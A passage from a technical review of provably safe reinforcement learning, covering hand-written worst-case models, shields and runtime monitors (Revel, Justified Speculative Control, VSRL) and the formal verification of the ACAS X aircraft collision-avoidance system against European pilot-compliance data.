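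Outright failure is harder to deal with, because if the brakes may fail completely, *b* is zero and no gap is safe. Könighofer and colleagues write that a model without sensor and actuator faults is too optimistic, while one in which they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. They recommend giving faults a probability, which means giving up the absolute guarantee for that part of the system. An engineer who wants to keep the guarantee could fit a second brake and assume that the two never fail together, but that assumption is also a limit that someone has to justify.

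### Other agents

Fulton and Platzer built the cruise-control model from which Anderson and colleagues took their benchmark. In the earlier version the follower sets the relative acceleration of the two cars directly, so the lead car has no braking of its own. In the notation above, and with u = v − w for the speed at which the gap closes, their test for accelerating amounts to

$$d \;\ge\; uT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(u+AT)^2}{2b}.$$

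At equal speeds, *u* is zero and, with the same numbers as before, the safe gap is 33 centimetres. The mathematics is correct if the lead car holds its speed, but if the lead car can brake, the proof fails at its first step because the actual next state can lie outside the set the model allows.

A common precaution is to treat the other agent as an adversary. In one of Könighofer and colleagues' demonstrations, a drone delivers packages while a second drone tries to collide with it. The shielded drone never crashed during training. Its shield assumes the second drone will make the worst move available, so the guarantee holds however that drone behaves, as long as the model includes every move it can make. If the model limits the second drone to one grid cell per turn but it can fly two, the proof fails, as it did for the braking car.

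### Disturbances

Wind, slopes and bumps change the state without anyone choosing them. Fulton and Platzer tested what happens when a model omits such a disturbance. They ran their shielded learner in a simulator that, with a probability of 5%, moved the cars two units closer together than the model allowed. The learned policies crashed from between 3 and 7 of about 20,000 starting states, depending on the length of training, compared with none when there was no disturbance. In a further test, raising the probability from 5% to 25% and then 50% increased the number of crashing starts from 3 to 18 and then 41.

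An ordinary learner crashed from more than 10,000 starts under the 5% disturbance, so the shield was still very useful, even though the theorem no longer applied to any of these runs.

Adding the disturbance to the model can make safety impossible to prove. P# contains no probabilities, so if the cars may jump two units closer at one step, they may do so at every step. The follower would then have to open the gap by two units per step to keep its distance, which may be impossible. If jumps physically cannot come in quick succession, the modeller can add a variable that counts the steps since the last jump and allow another only after, say, ten steps. Otherwise, the modeller has to accept either a probabilistic proof or none.

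A strict approach can lower an agent's reward, as Könighofer and colleagues' second demonstration shows. Wind has a 5% chance of pushing a drone off course near some buildings. A shield that allowed no risk over the next 20 steps sent the drone the long way round, and the drone ended training with a lower reward than under shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5%.

### Delay between decisions

The reaction time *T* accounts for more than half of the 39.1 metres. A model without it gives a gap of 18.8 metres, and the proof fails because the car is still accelerating when the model has it braking. *T* has to cover the whole delay between the lead car starting to brake and the follower starting to brake, including the time until the next sensor reading, the computation and the build-up of brake pressure.

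Models that advance in steps have a related problem. A proof that checks the state only every half second doesn't cover the moments in between, when a fast drone could pass through the corner of a building. Fulton and Platzer avoid this by describing the cars' motion with differential equations and letting each round last for any time up to *T*, so their proof covers every instant.

### Sensing error

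A shield acts on a measured state, which may differ from the real one. If the radar can overstate the lead car's speed by 1 m/s, the follower needs a gap of 42.8 metres instead of 39.1, and an error of up to a metre in the measured distance adds another metre. Without these margins, the shield can approve an action that causes a crash, because it checks the action only against the measured state.

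To repair the proof, let M(o) be the set of all states that could produce the sensor reading *o*. The monitor should approve action *a* only if

$$\bigcup_{s \in M(o)} P\#(s,a) \subseteq \varphi.$$

The backup policy has to pass the same test. The calculation is manageable if M(o) is a small interval around the reading, but much harder when sensors reveal only part of the state. Könighofer and colleagues note that finding a policy may then be undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case, though shields that forbid some safe actions are still possible for non-trivial examples. An error interval does not help when a camera fails to recognise the lead car at all, and they say that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

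### Starting states and time horizon

An inductive proof needs a first step, so the model has to specify where the agent may start. Fulton and Platzer require an initial gap of at least u²/(2b). A car closing at 20 m/s on a steady lead car needs 33.3 metres, so if it starts 30 metres behind, it crashes even if it brakes at once and as hard as it can. Fulton and Platzer left out such starting states when they evaluated their policies. On a real road, something outside the proof has to keep the car out of those states before the agent takes over. After that, a car cutting in from the next lane can put the agent in one of them at any time, unless the model also limits cutting in.

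The time horizon is the number of steps that the proof covers. An inductive invariant covers any number of steps, but many verifiers prove safety only for a fixed number because that is easier. Anderson and colleagues used a fixed number in all their experiments, where the guarantee holds for that many steps from any state in φ. Each training episode lasted at most 100 or 200 steps, depending on the benchmark, so a guarantee of that length would have covered a whole episode.

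A horizon that is too short can make an unsafe policy look safe. Suppose the follower starts 39 metres behind a lead car moving at constant speed, closes at 2 m/s and never brakes. It will crash after 19.5 seconds, but a proof over 100 steps of 0.1 seconds covers only the first 10 seconds and would miss the crash. Könighofer and colleagues suggest basing the horizon on the length of the mission, the life of the battery or the time that a safety procedure needs.

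### Straight-line bounds on curved functions

So far the equations have been simple enough to solve by hand. A verification program has to check whether any combination of states and actions within the model leads to an unsafe state, which is far easier if every relation is linear or piecewise linear. Many tools for verifying neural networks accept only such relations. These tools can handle networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and otherwise pass the input on unchanged, because these networks are piecewise linear. However, the equations of physics often contain sines, squares and products of variables, which are not.

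The usual solution is to replace each curved function with an upper and a lower bound made of straight lines. Anderson and colleagues did this by hand for the trigonometric functions in some of their benchmarks. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) automates this step. It first breaks a formula into a chain of single operations, so that sin(x² + y − log z) becomes a square, a logarithm, an addition, a subtraction and a sine. It then bounds each curved operation over the range of values its input can take.

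Take sin x for *x* between 0 and 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The curve bends downwards here, so a straight line between its endpoints lies below it and a tangent lies above it. The line through the endpoints has a slope of sin(0.5)/0.5 = 0.95885. The tangent at the midpoint, 0.25, is 0.96891x + 0.00518. Rounding the first line down and the second one up gives

$$0.9588\,x \;\le\; \sin x \;\le\; 0.9690\,x + 0.0052 \qquad (0 \le x \le 0.5).$$

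The bounds are at most about 0.0103 apart. They have to be rounded outwards, since rounding inwards could exclude true values. OVERT similarly shifts its bounds outwards by a small margin to guard against computer rounding errors.

For an inverted pendulum on a one-metre rod, gravity produces an angular acceleration of 9.8 sin θ. If the pendulum starts at rest at θ = 0.25 and falls freely for one step of 0.1 seconds, the deterministic stepped equation gives a speed of about 0.2425 radians per second. The worst-case model instead gives a set of possible next states, with speeds from 0.2349 to 0.2426, which contains that value.

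Engineers often replace sin x with *x* for small angles, which would give 0.2450 here. This is a good approximation but an unsound model, because the single value it gives is wrong. Sidrane and colleagues make the same objection to approximations fitted to data, because a proof that the approximate system is safe does not carry over to the real one. The stepped equation also only approximates a pendulum's continuous motion, so a model of a real pendulum needs a further margin for that error.

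The bounds also hold only on the interval used to derive them. At *x* = 1 the lower line gives 0.9588, which is above sin 1 ≈ 0.8415, so it is no longer a lower bound. The modeller must either show that *x* stays below 0.5 or add more pieces.

Loose bounds, like a loose limit on braking, can lead the verifier to report a crash that the real system could never have, which Sidrane and colleagues call a spurious counterexample. Splitting the interval at 0.25 and bounding each half separately reduces the widest gap from 0.0103 to about 0.0032, but it gives the verifier more pieces to work through. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) describes a method that builds on OVERT's bounds but loses less precision because it also keeps the original curved formulas, so the verifier can still use the exact relation.

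### When a few variables can stand for a whole system

The cruise-control model has three variables, *d*, *v* and *w*. A real car also has a fuel level, an engine temperature, a driver and thousands of other properties. Using a few variables in place of the full state is called abstraction. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone, whose safety model can omit the temperature and the destination.

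Let α(s) be the abstract state that corresponds to the real state *s*. For the car, α keeps the gap and the two speeds and discards the rest. The abstract model is sound if every real transition corresponds to one that it allows:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(s') \in P\#(\alpha(s), a).$$

Every unsafe real state must also map to an unsafe abstract state. When both conditions hold, every real run corresponds to a run of the abstract model, so if no abstract run reaches an unsafe state, no real run does either.

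The condition has to hold for every real state that shares the same abstract one, so omitting a variable can violate it. Fuel level can be left out if the brakes work equally well on a full and an empty tank, but leaving out brake temperature may violate the condition. Two cars can have the same gap and speeds, but if one has just come down a mountain, its hot brakes might deliver 4 m/s² where the other's deliver 6. In a model with *b* = 6, the car with hot brakes makes transitions that P# does not allow. The modeller can lower *b* to 4 for all cars, which raises the safe gap to 79.1 metres, or add brake temperature as a fourth variable, which makes the model larger.

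Probabilistic guarantees need a stricter form of abstraction. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use robust MDPs, in which each transition probability is known only to lie in a set. They merge two real states only if both have the same safety labels, the same available actions and the same sets of possible probabilities for the next abstract state. They prove that a shield computed on the merged model is then sound for the full system, even if that system has infinitely many states.

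Their proof that the shield also permits a nearly optimal policy needs the extra condition that the history of abstract states and actions determines the real history. Otherwise the best safe policy might act differently in two real states that the shield cannot distinguish. For example, a shield without a brake thermometer has to hold a car with cool brakes to the 79-metre gap, even if the agent can read the temperature and has learned that 39 metres would be enough.

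## The case for writing the model by hand

The cruise-control proof needed little more than limits on braking, acceleration and delay, and engineers know such limits for many of the machines they build. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* argues that accurate models are often available in traditional control engineering, and that the controllers built on them work well. If so, the main difficulty is getting an agent to learn well within the limits a model sets.

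Three systems make the best case for writing the model by hand. Revel improves its shield during training, Justified Speculative Control checks whether the environment still fits the model, and VSRL learns from images.

### How Revel improves its shield

Earlier shields stayed fixed throughout training. If the invariant φ is small, a fixed shield holds the agent back for good, however well the agent learns. Anderson and colleagues therefore designed Revel to replace both the backup policy *g* and φ as training goes on. A person supplies the worst-case model P#, a first backup policy and an invariant that proves it safe. Revel then repeats three steps:

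1. Lift. Revel trains a neural network *f* to imitate *g* and combines the two into the shielded policy *h*, which at first behaves much like *g*.
2. Update. The agent acts with *h*, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts *f* to lower the cost. Since *g* and φ stay the same, every version of *h* is safe.
3. Project. Revel looks for a new backup policy that imitates *h* as closely as possible, along with an invariant that proves it safe. The next round starts from these.

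On the row of cells, suppose *g* is "always move left" with the invariant {1, 2}, and the network now favours moving right. The shield blocks that move in both cells. A project step might then find the policy "move right in cells 1 and 2, move left in cells 3 and 4". Under this policy the agent can reach cell 4 but never cell 5, so {1, 2, 3, 4} is an invariant, and the new shield lets the agent move right from cells 1 and 2.

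In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah specifically praises making the shield for a particular policy. Any one policy visits only a small part of the state space, so such a shield is easier to compute and can allow more actions than one that covers every possible state.

The project step is the hard one because the new backup policy has to be simple enough for a program to verify. Anderson and colleagues use piecewise linear policies, which divide the state space into regions with flat boundaries and make the action a linear function of the state within each region. For a car, one region's rule might set the acceleration to k₁ times the gap plus k₂ times the closing speed.

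Revel picks a region, cuts it in two and fits a new rule to each half. To fit a rule, it draws a box around the current coefficients, with one interval for k₁ and one for k₂, and trims the box until abstract interpretation proves that every rule inside it is safe under P#. It then adjusts the coefficients slightly to imitate the network better. If this takes them out of the box, it moves them back to the nearest point inside, then draws a new box and repeats.

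Each box only has to be about as large as one adjustment, so Revel verifies the rules close to its path instead of all possible rules.

### What limits Revel's learning

Anderson and colleagues also prove a bound on Revel's regret, which is how much worse its backup policies perform, on average, than the best policy of the same simple form. More training rounds lower the bound, but only to a floor that depends on how closely the project step imitates the network, on noise and bias in the learning algorithm's estimates, and on how often the shield overrides the network.

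The last of these matters because the network learns nothing useful from a step on which the shield acts. A conservative model therefore impairs learning by causing more overrides, in addition to blocking good actions. The bound rests on simplifying assumptions that the safety proof doesn't need, such as a cost function that is convex in the policy.

### Revel's ten benchmarks

Anderson and colleagues tested Revel on ten simulated control problems. In four of them, a car must reach a destination without breaking a speed limit, in one or two dimensions and with or without noise. In three, a robot or car must get past an obstacle. The other three are the cruise-control task, a pendulum that must swing upright without turning too fast, and an underpowered car that must rock back and forth to climb one hill without going over the hill behind it. SPICE, a later system that learns its model, was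 tested on the same benchmarks.

For each problem, Anderson and colleagues wrote a piecewise linear worst-case model from the physics of the environment. They compared Revel with CPO, which limits expected cost, and with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradients), a standard learning algorithm, with a penalty added for violations. They also cut CPO's tolerance for violations from 25 to 1. The table gives the average number of violations per run over five runs and the share of Revel's training time spent computing shields.

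| Benchmark | DDPG violations | CPO violations | Revel's time on shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| mountain-car | 0 | 3.6 | 73.7% |
| road | 0 | 0 | 90.8% |
| road-2d | 113.4 | 70.8 | 95.1% |
| noisy-road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 93.0% |
| noisy-road-2d | 107.4 | 0 | 96.5% |
| obstacle | 12.4 | 1.0 | 86.5% |
| obstacle2 | 96 | 118.6 | 83.2% |
| pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 8.0% |
| cruise control | 4 | 673 | 4.9% |
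| car-racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 78.5% |

DDPG and CPO each had violations on eight benchmarks, but not the same eight, and neither algorithm was consistently safer. On the pendulum, CPO had 9,906 violations in a run of 100,000 steps, while DDPG had 92. On car-racing, DDPG had more than 200 times as many as CPO. The paper lists no count for Revel, whose proof rules out violations.

Revel gave up little performance for this safety. It did about as well as DDPG or better on seven benchmarks and slightly worse on two. It beat CPO on four and did slightly worse on two. On four benchmarks, it also beat a version of itself that kept the initial hand-written shield throughout, and on two of those the margin was wide. So a person can start with a crude shield and leave much of the improvement to Revel.

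In the cruise-control runs, the follower with the fixed shield slowed down early and stayed well back. Revel's updated shields improved on this by letting it close the gap faster and brake later without hitting the lead car. The example policies from DDPG and CPO braked too late and crashed.

The main drawback was computing time. On eight of the benchmarks, Revel spent an average of 87% of its time on shields, and on one obstacle task the shields took 27,818 seconds, or nearly eight hours. The pendulum took only 113 seconds because its safety property, like that of cruise control, is simple.

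### What Revel's experiments leave open

The time limit on Revel's guarantee matters less than it may seem, because the step count restarts whenever an action passes the monitor's test, since the agent is then back in φ. The guarantee could therefore run out only if the backup policy had to act for many steps in a row.

A larger gap in the experiments is that Anderson and colleagues report no test in which the simulator does something P# excludes. They wrote each model from the physics of the environment they then simulated, so they could check its limits against known equations. The results show that an agent can learn well inside a sound hand-written model, but they are not evidence that people can write a sound model of a machine whose equations nobody knows exactly.

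### A model written as a program

Fulton and Platzer take the possibility of a wrong model more seriously in their method, Justified Speculative Control. Their slides on the method include the heading "Accurate, analyzable models often exist!" and, a little later, "Perfect, analyzable models don't exist!"

They write the worst-case model as a hybrid program, which mixes ordinary program steps with differential equations. The logic for proving things about such programs is differential dynamic logic. Their introductory example is a car on a straight road, with position *p*, speed *v* and acceleration *a*:

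$$v \ge 0 \wedge A > 0 \;\rightarrow\; \bigl[\,\bigl((a := A \,\cup\, a := 0);\; \{p' = v,\; v' = a\}\bigr)^{*}\,\bigr]\; v \ge 0.$$

The symbol ∪ marks a choice, so the car either accelerates at *A* or coasts. The part in curly brackets lets the car move according to the equations for any length of time, and the star repeats the whole cycle any number of times. The square brackets mean that what follows them holds in every state the program can reach. So the formula means that a car which starts with a speed of zero or more, and only accelerates or coasts, never rolls backwards.

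A hybrid program does the same job as P#. It leaves choices and durations open, so one cycle from a given state can lead to many states, and the proof has to cover all of them.

Fulton and Platzer prove such formulas in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that checks every step of a proof. Each proof depends on a loop invariant, an inductive invariant for the program's repeated cycle.

Their cruise-control model is a formula of this kind, only a few lines long. The follower may always open the gap, may hold its relative speed when that speed is zero, and may close the gap only if a condition on distance and speed is met. Such a model leaves the agent plenty to learn. For example, always opening the gap would be safe, but the car would lose sight of the one in front.

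### Checking the model while the agent runs

A proof about a hybrid program applies to a real car only while the car behaves as the program allows. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) start from the premise that any model "necessarily deviates from the real world". Their method, ModelPlex, turns a proved formula into arithmetic tests that a computer can run during operation, and produces a proof that the tests are correct.

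Fulton and Platzer use two such tests. The controller monitor asks whether the model permits the proposed action. The model monitor compares the states before and after an action and asks whether the model can account for the change. For the car on the straight road, if the car accelerated for a time *t*, the model monitor requires

$$v_{\text{after}} = v_{\text{before}} + At, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = p_{\text{before}} + v_{\text{before}}\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}At^2.$$

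With A = 2 m/s², a car that starts at 10 m/s should travel 5.25 metres in half a second and reach 11 m/s. If the sensors report 6 metres, something has happened that the model does not cover, such as a push from behind. The slightest sensor noise would also violate these exact equations, so a model for a real car has to allow ranges of values. Fulton and Platzer note that a monitor may raise false alarms, but a run that passes it is guaranteed to be safe.

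Before each action, the agent uses the model monitor to check whether what just happened fits the model. If it does, the agent chooses among the actions that the controller monitor permits. If it doesn't, the agent may choose any action. Fulton and Platzer call this speculation and consider it justified because the list of safe actions came from a model that has just proved wrong. For instance, if an obstacle appears that the model leaves out, an action on the list could cause a crash, and an action the model forbids might avoid one.

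Dropping every restriction seems a strong response to a small error. If a gust moves a car half a metre too far forward, braking is still sensible, and it is still the action the model supports. The monitor also detects an error only after it has happened. If the gap between two cars suddenly shrinks, the next reading shows the change, but by then the follower may be too close to stop. The step after that may fit the model, which brings the restrictions back even though no action is safe any longer.

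So a monitor cannot repair a proof whose model has failed, but it does alert the operator when the proof no longer applies. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the proofs to the executable code that controls the machine, and they tried this on ordinary robot hardware. The safety of the whole system then depends on whether the physical model is faithful, which verified monitors check during operation.

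### Results on cruise control

Fulton and Platzer tested their method with Q-learning on a simplified grid of distances and speeds. In the first experiment, the simulator behaved as the model described. They trained one learner with the monitors and one without, then ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting states.

| Outcome after 100,000 training steps | With monitors | Without monitors |
|---|---|---|
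| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
| Fell too far behind | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Kept a steady distance | 473 | 72 |

The monitored learner never entered an unsafe state during training either. It reached the goal of a steady distance more than six times as often as the ordinary learner, but still from fewer than 4% of the starting states, and it fell behind and lost the lead car from the rest. Fulton and Platzer's figures show that it fell behind more often than the ordinary learner, although they write that it did so less often.

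This is weak evidence that safe learning is also efficient. But the poor performance may be due more to the learner than to the model, since Fulton and Platzer call their Q-learning naive and expect better algorithms to fit the same scheme.

Unlike Revel's experiments, Fulton and Platzer's other experiments made the simulator violate the model with random two-unit jumps. They also tested a variant of their method that rewards the agent for returning to behaviour the model describes after a departure from it. With jumps on 5%, 25% and 50% of steps, the variant crashed from 2, 16 and 34 starting states, compared with 3, 18 and 41 for the basic method. (The slides give 24 instead of 34.) These differences are too small to show whether the variant is better.

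With either version, a slightly wrong model still prevented nearly all the crashes, although the theorem did not guarantee this. In a 2019 follow-up, the same researchers let the agent use several candidate models instead of one.

### Learning from pixels

Revel and Justified Speculative Control read the exact positions and speeds from the simulator. A robot has to work them out from its sensors, and a camera image contains far too many pixels for anyone to write a worst-case model of how they change. In VSRL ("verifiably safe reinforcement learning"), Hunt and colleagues instead write the model for a few objects and train a detector to find them in the image.

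To train the detector, they took one picture of each object that matters for safety and one picture of the background. A program pasted the objects onto the background at many positions and angles to make training images. This happened before the agent took any action.

During training, the policy, a neural network, receives the whole image and proposes an action. The detector turns each image into a short list of positions, and a controller monitor from a KeYmaera X proof tests the proposed action against that list. If the action fails, VSRL picks at random from the actions that pass.

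In one test environment, a simple game, the agent collects Xs and avoids Os. The hand-written model covers only the positions of the agent and the Os. Nobody has to define the Xs, because the network learns from the pixels that they bring reward. This is a strong argument for hand-written models, since their size depends on the dangers in an environment rather than the complexity of the task.

Hunt and colleagues also prove that the random replacement does not, in principle, harm learning. They treat the shield as part of the environment, so an unsafe action has the effect of a random safe one. The best policy in this altered environment earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original.

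They compared VSRL with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard algorithm they had built it on. VSRL took no unsafe actions in any environment. The other results are medians over at least four runs.

| Environment | PPO's unsafe actions | PPO's final reward | VSRL's final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xs and Os | 14,108 | 10 | 14.5 |
| Cruise control | 13,983 | 529 | 967 |
| Reaching a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
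| Clearing up messes | 3,819 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

VSRL did clearly better than PPO on the first two tasks and about equally well on the others, where both agents struggled. Its advantage on the first task is uncertain, because in the 2020 preprint both agents earn a reward of 10.5 on that task and PPO takes 7,500 unsafe actions.

In the last environment, safety and reward conflict. When the agent hits an obstacle, the obstacle disappears and new messes take its place, which the agent is rewarded for clearing up. An agent trained only to maximize reward can therefore earn more by colliding with obstacles. VSRL's shield prevents these collisions without requiring anyone to tune a penalty for them.

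### What the guarantee assumes about the detector

VSRL's guarantee needs an accurate model of the objects' movements, and it also needs a limit on the detector's errors. Hunt and colleagues assume that the detector always places each object within a fixed distance of its true position. For a robot heading towards a fixed obstacle, the monitor's test then amounts to

$$2B(d - \varepsilon) \;>\; v^2 + (a + B)(aT^2 + 2Tv),$$

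where *d* is the measured distance, *v* the speed, *a* the proposed acceleration, *B* the strongest braking, *T* the longest time between decisions and ε the allowance for detection errors. This is the stopping-distance rule from the cruise-control example with a stationary car in front. Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, brakes at up to 1 m/s² and decides every tenth of a second. It may then hold its speed only if the measured distance is more than 60 centimetres plus ε.

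Hunt and colleagues call their assumption strong. Nobody has a method for proving that a detector's errors stay within a limit, and there is no compelling evidence that detectors only misplace objects and never miss them. The experiments used simple shapes on a plain background, which are among the easiest cases for a detector. The robots also had separate sensors for speed and heading.

Besides small errors, their theorem requires the measured positions to move as the model allows. If a parked robot's measured position flickers by a centimetre, the robot seems to jump, which the differential equations do not permit. A careful modeller would have to add the flicker to the model.

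VSRL therefore keeps the hand-written model small by moving much of the difficulty to the detector. This may be a good trade, since people can test a detector on millions of images without putting an agent in danger. But such tests give a statistical result, so the system no longer has an end-to-end proof.

### How much work the models took

None of these papers reports how many hours people spent on models, but they describe what people had to supply. For Revel, Anderson and colleagues wrote a worst-case model and a starting shield for each of ten benchmarks. Some of the models also needed straight-line bounds for curved functions.

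Justified Speculative Control needed one short model, but it also needed a computer-checked proof. Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that detailed physical models take a lot of work to develop and are often intractable to verify, which is a reason to keep a model as small as the safety property allows.

Hunt and colleagues saved much of this work by reusing models. Their cruise-control model came from a 2016 tutorial on KeYmaera, the forerunner of KeYmaera X. They used a 2013 model of a ground robot avoiding obstacles for both the goal-reaching and mess-clearing tasks, although the two have different rewards. A model that describes only the dangers can be reused wherever the dangers are the same, so writing and proving it once may be enough for many tasks.

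A new kind of environment still needs a new model and a new proof. Hunt and colleagues write that verifying hybrid systems is "undecidable in theory and difficult in practice". For the models they used, experts had written tactics, small programs that guide the theorem prover through a proof. Running the finished monitor takes little computation by comparison, because it only evaluates one formula for each action.

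### Generating the model from a simulator

In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Stefan Pranger and Bettina Könighofer see the difficulty of building models as one of the main reasons why few practitioners use shields. Building a model requires knowledge of a specialist modelling language such as PRISM and skill in deciding which details the model can leave out.

Users of MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds with slippery floors and hostile agents, don't have to write the model or even look at it. A single command translates a grid world's definition into a human-readable PRISM model. Another program computes the risk of every action in every state, and the learning algorithm can then choose only actions whose risk is below a set limit.

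Pranger and Könighofer tried this on a grid where the agent must cross slippery tiles next to lava and slips to one side with a probability of 0.1. With risk limits of 0.01 and 0.001, the shielded agents reached a high reward early and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In a second grid, where an adversary hunts the agent and the risk limit is zero, the shielded agent quickly learned the task, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture.

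A person who writes a model of a program can misread the program or forget a case. Generating the model avoids these errors because the model and the environment come from the same definition, so they agree as long as the translator is correct. The method works only for small environments so far, because the software has to list every state.

Testing a generated model against a simulator shows much less about the physical world, because the simulator is itself a hand-written model. Someone decided that the agent slips with a probability of 0.1 and never slides three tiles at once. If a real floor is more slippery than that, the simulator and the generated model are wrong in the same way, and testing one against the other won't reveal the error. An agent in a simulator can also fall into lava repeatedly without harm, so safe exploration matters least where the model is certain to match the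 environment.

Pranger and Könighofer plan similar translators for other simulators, including Isaac Lab, which researchers use for robotics. That would spare engineers from writing the same physics twice. They would still have to find out how far a real robot's behavior can differ from the simulation, and widen the model's limits to cover the difference.

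## Where hand-written models hold and where they fail

Revel, Justified Speculative Control and VSRL all ran in simulators. Aircraft and cars are a harder test of hand-written models, because a worst-case model needs bounds on what pilots and drivers will do as well as on what their machines can do. Engineers have written such models for both, and radar recordings of European air traffic show how well some of the bounds match real flights.

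### A collision avoidance system for aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X as a successor to TCAS, the collision avoidance system from the 1970s. Both systems detect another aircraft on a collision course (the intruder) and tell the pilot to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. ACAS X is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

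Its advice comes from a table of scores. The designers computed the table from a Markov decision process that penalizes near collisions heavily and each alert slightly, so that the system does not disturb pilots too often. Much like a trained neural network, the table is an optimized policy that nobody has proved safe. It divides the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, too many for a direct proof.

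In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) ignored the table at first and wrote a small model of two aircraft as a hybrid program. For each type of advisory, they worked out a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near collision. They proved these regions correct in KeYmaera X and then compared them with the advice in the table.

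The model rests on a handful of limits:

- The pilot starts to comply within a set delay, which the ACAS X specification puts at 5 seconds for a first advisory and 3 for a strengthened one.
- The pilot then accelerates at no less than a quarter of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, or a third of *g* for a strengthened advisory.
- Until then, the aircraft's vertical acceleration stays below a limit, usually half of *g*.
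- The intruder keeps its vertical speed, and neither aircraft turns.

The effect of these limits is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose two aircraft fly level towards each other at the same height, and ACAS X tells one pilot to climb at a speed *v*. After a delay δ, the aircraft accelerates upwards at *a* until it reaches *v*. The acceleration costs v/(2a) seconds compared with climbing at *v* from the start. If the aircraft stays level during the delay, it gains the necessary height *h* in time provided that the horizontal distance *r* satisfies

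$$r \;\ge\; r_p + r_v\left(\delta + \frac{h}{v} + \frac{v}{2a}\right),$$

where r_v is the closing speed and r_p is the 500-foot horizontal limit. With a closing speed of 1,000 feet per second, an advised climb of 25 feet per second (1,500 feet per minute) and a delay of 5 seconds, the distance is about 11,050 feet, or 1.8 nautical miles. The pilot's delay accounts for 5,000 feet of it.

The full model is stricter because it allows the aircraft to climb or descend during the delay. A pilot who accelerated downward at half of *g* for 5 seconds would lose 200 feet and be descending at 4,800 feet per minute. Reaching the advised climb rate would then take another 13 seconds. Jeannin and colleagues concede that such a worst case may be unrealistic.

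### Comparing the safe regions with the real advice

The comparison covered 648 billion combinations of position, speed and previous advice, under 16 sets of assumptions about the pilot's delay and acceleration. It took about eight days on a cluster of 480 processor cores.

Jeannin and colleagues first checked whether each advisory would be safe if the pilot followed it forever. They limited this test to about 196 billion states in which ACAS X had not yet issued an advisory. In about 15 billion of these (8%), the table's advice failed although another advisory would have passed. Many of these failures are deliberate, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice to avoid a needless alarm and strengthens it if the danger persists.

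The second test therefore allowed a later advisory to correct an earlier one. The number of failures fell to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumptions about the pilot.

One failure from the first test shows what such a model can find. An aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. The intruder is 600 feet higher, descending at 1,500 feet per minute, and will pass overhead or underneath in 20 seconds. If both keep their vertical speeds, the climbing aircraft gains 660 feet, the intruder loses 500, and they pass 560 feet apart. But the table's advice is not to climb. A pilot who obeys at once levels off about 70 feet higher, and the intruder arrives only about 30 feet above. So the advice causes a near collision unless ACAS X changes it in time. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulations and was correcting it.

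This is good evidence that people can write useful models of real machines. A few equations were enough to describe the aircraft's motion, and the model exposed odd behaviour in a system far too large to verify directly. But it did not prove ACAS X safe, because the comparison covered only the listed states, not the points between them, and assumed that the system has exact values for every position and speed. Some failures may also be false alarms, because the safe regions leave out some encounters that are safe.

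### How pilots respond

The pilot's response is the model's weakest assumption. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, tested it for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization. They examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, taken from a year of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours. The advisories came from TCAS II rather than ACAS X, but in both systems the standard response is for the pilot to react within 5 seconds and accelerate at a quarter of *g*.

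Drozdowski and Michalski report in *What's Going On Up There?* that pilots followed only 38% of the advisories and ignored 58% or flew in the opposite direction. Compliance improved markedly 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots were still flying almost a third incorrectly. According to FlightGlobal, compliance with orders to climb or descend never exceeded 30%, however long the advisory lasted.

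Sources differ on how often pilots did the opposite of what TCAS advised. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, from the controllers' federation IFATCA, gives 34%, whereas FlightGlobal gives up to 22%. The study has several editions and two scoring methods, which may explain the gap.

These percentages do not directly measure how often pilots violate the model. If a pilot is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when told to climb, and responds exactly as the model requires, the aircraft has only just stopped descending after 8 seconds. The stricter scoring method counts this as a failure. The more lenient method counts a climb of over 2,200 feet per minute as excessive, although the safe regions that assume the pilot follows the advice forever allow it. Radar also updates only every 4 seconds, so the timing is imprecise. But no scoring rule is likely to fully account for a third of advisories still going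 wrong after 12 seconds.

The same study bears on three other assumptions, although Michalski and Drozdowski did not collect the data for this purpose.

| Assumption | European radar data |
|---|---|
| There is only one intruder | No encounter with several intruders among 1,084 |
| The intruder keeps its vertical speed | Both aircraft received an advisory in 172 of 1,084 encounters |
| The pilot responds within 5 seconds at a quarter of *g* | Pilots followed 38% of advisories, with better results after 12 seconds |
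| The system is on and able to give orders | TCAS was out of service on 1.4% of flights and limited to warnings on 0.6% |

The single-intruder assumption held throughout. The assumption about the intruder's vertical speed is doubtful whenever both aircraft receive an advisory, because each pilot may then be changing speed to follow it. The last row comes from a 14-day sample of about 122,000 airline flights.

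Lengthening the delay in the model to 12 seconds would cover slow pilots, but it would also raise the safe distance in the example from 11,050 to 18,050 feet. No finite delay covers a pilot who never complies. In a 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions. A model containing only two aircraft and an advisory can't represent that conflict because it leaves out the controller.

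### Allowing the intruder to manoeuvre

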